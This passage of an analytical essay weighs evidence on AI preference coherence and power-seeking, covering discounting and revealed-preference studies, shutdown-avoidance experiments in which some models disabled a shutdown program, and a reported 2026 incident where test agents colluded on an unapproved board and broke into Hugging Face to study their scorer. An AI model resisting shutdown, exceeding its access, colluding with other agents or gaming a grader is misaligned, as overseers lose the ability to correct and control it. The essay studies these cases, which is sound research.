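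Their results on time suggest that larger models are less like ideal agents in how they discount future rewards. An ideal agent in an MDP discounts by the same factor at every step, so its choice between two rewards doesn't change just because both are delayed by the same amount. As models got larger, a hyperbolic curve fitted their choices better and a constant factor fitted them worse. Suppose an agent with a hyperbolic curve values a reward at its amount divided by (1 + 0.1 × months of delay). It prefers $1,000 now to $1,150 in two months, which it values at $958. If both payments are delayed by a year, it values them at $455 and $479, so it prefers the larger one. People show similar reversals, so larger models may be becoming more like the people who wrote their training text, which would also make the models' rankings of outcomes more orderly.

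The results on power are mixed too. Mazeika and colleagues scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI system. Larger models were generally more averse to power that relies on force, but models' moderate preference for other kinds of power showed no trend with size. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. This resembles the goal protection that the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, but rating a future as undesirable is different from trying to prevent it. Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show present models resisting changes to their values.

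### From rankings to actions

A model can rank things consistently without being motivated by the ranking. If it ranks countries by area, for example, its answers will be transitive even though it doesn't care about any of the countries. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferences of the kind Mazeika and colleagues measured affect how well a model works. They first confirmed that seven newer models have orderly preferences, finding that a utility function fitted to some of each model's choices predicted 94.4% of the rest. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an imagined competition. The prompt said that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund something the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without seeing the prize.

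| Difference between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first version | Model and task combinations with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked prize against low-ranked prize | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Plea to do well against no plea | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

A plea made the models write better, so they had room to improve, but a prize they supposedly wanted made no measurable difference. When the prize was harmful, judges preferred the entries to those written for no prize only 40.5% of the time. Models therefore do react to some consequences, perhaps because developers train them to avoid helping with harm. The experiment doesn't show whether the models believed in the sponsor, and a writing contest may be the wrong place to look for goals that appear only in long tasks. Still, the results show that we can't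 infer directly from a model's orderly choices that it will work towards the outcomes it prefers.

Other studies find consistent preferences in some kinds of question but not others. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked six models what a described customer would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. A customer who would pay $300 for one room and $250 for another should find them equally attractive when the first costs $50 more. But when asked directly what price difference would make two offers equally attractive, the models persistently gave answers that disagreed with their first ones, and repeating the questions did not remove the gap. The models were judging on someone else's behalf, so the results bear only indirectly on their own goals. They do show that a model's answers can be transitive and still not fit a single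 utility function when the size of preferences matters as well as their order.

Choices that have consequences may be a better guide to a model's preferences than what the model says it prefers. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain results and found that the preferences inferred from those choices described later actions much better than the models' stated preferences did. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites work that found only moderate coherence in such revealed preferences. Expected-utility arguments concern what an agent does, so measurements of choices are the most relevant to them, and these are also the measurements in which models look least like ideal agents.

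### Models that avoid shutdown

Some experiments look directly for the predicted behaviour. In a well-known experiment from 2025, Palisade Research gave language models a series of short problems to solve on a computer and notified them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models disabled the shutdown program and kept working.

Critics answered that the model had received conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to let the computer shut down, and had misinterpreted which took priority. When researchers at Google DeepMind stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering with it. Palisade Research then reported that some models still interfered after explicit instructions not to, at rates that depended strongly on the instruction's wording and placement.

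If clearer wording stops a model from resisting shutdown, the model had no strong goal of staying on. But staying on to finish a task is what instrumental convergence describes. Varying the task would distinguish the explanations better than varying the wording. A model that only aims to finish its work should accept shutdown once the last problem is done, while a model that has learned to keep itself running should not. Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't predict which will happen, because it covers every reward function on the states, including those that give reward for being on.

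### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets and was not a target of the test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

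The agents gained access they had not been given, used it for their own ends and cooperated against the rules of the test. In these respects, the incident resembles the predictions about power-seeking. But METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at the narrower goal of understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, not at stealing the answers. This fits the experiments on o3, whose behaviour came to depend more on its beliefs about the grader as training went on. An agent that wants a good score has a reason to study the scorer, and breaking into another company's computers is a way to do that.

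An agent's later behavior depends on its motive. An agent that seeks the scorer's approval may behave well where nobody is scoring it, or where it believes the scorer punishes break-ins. An agent that seeks access for many purposes would be harder to correct. The incident doesn't show which motive the agents had, because the test gave them all the same kind of goal.

### One incident and most reward functions

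Clark describes the power-seeking theorems as results about tendencies across the space of goals, not facts about any particular agent. If a robot in a three-room environment presses its off switch, that is therefore not a counterexample, because pressing it is optimal under a quarter of the ways to assign the robot's rewards. A robot that stays on doesn't confirm the theorem either, because the proof doesn't depend on how any robot behaves.

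Evidence can bear on whether the idealized results transfer to trained systems, but a single case provides little. Suppose someone is evenly divided between two views of how trained agents acquire goals. On the first, 75% of agents avoid shutdown, as for the robot. On the second, 50% do, the highest figure Gallow would give for an agent with random desires. Seeing one agent avoid shutdown raises the probability of the first view from 50% to 60%, while seeing one accept it lowers the probability to 33%. These calculations assume that training picks goals in the way one of the two views describes, but developers may train a model specifically to accept shutdown.

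A large number of agents adds little evidence if they share a goal. The 1,200 agents in the July test came from one developer and faced the same kind of scoring, so they are closer to one sample than to 1,200 independent ones. About 500 of them didn't join the attack, though some may not have known about it. Incidents also become public because they are alarming, and outsiders rarely learn how often agents had a similar opportunity and didn't take it. To compare agents with different goals, researchers would have to vary the goal deliberately while holding skill fixed, as in the experiment on retargetability.

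A single incident can still refute a universal claim. This one shows that an agent can leave the boundaries of a test without being told to, and developers can act on that without knowing which actions are optimal for most reward functions.
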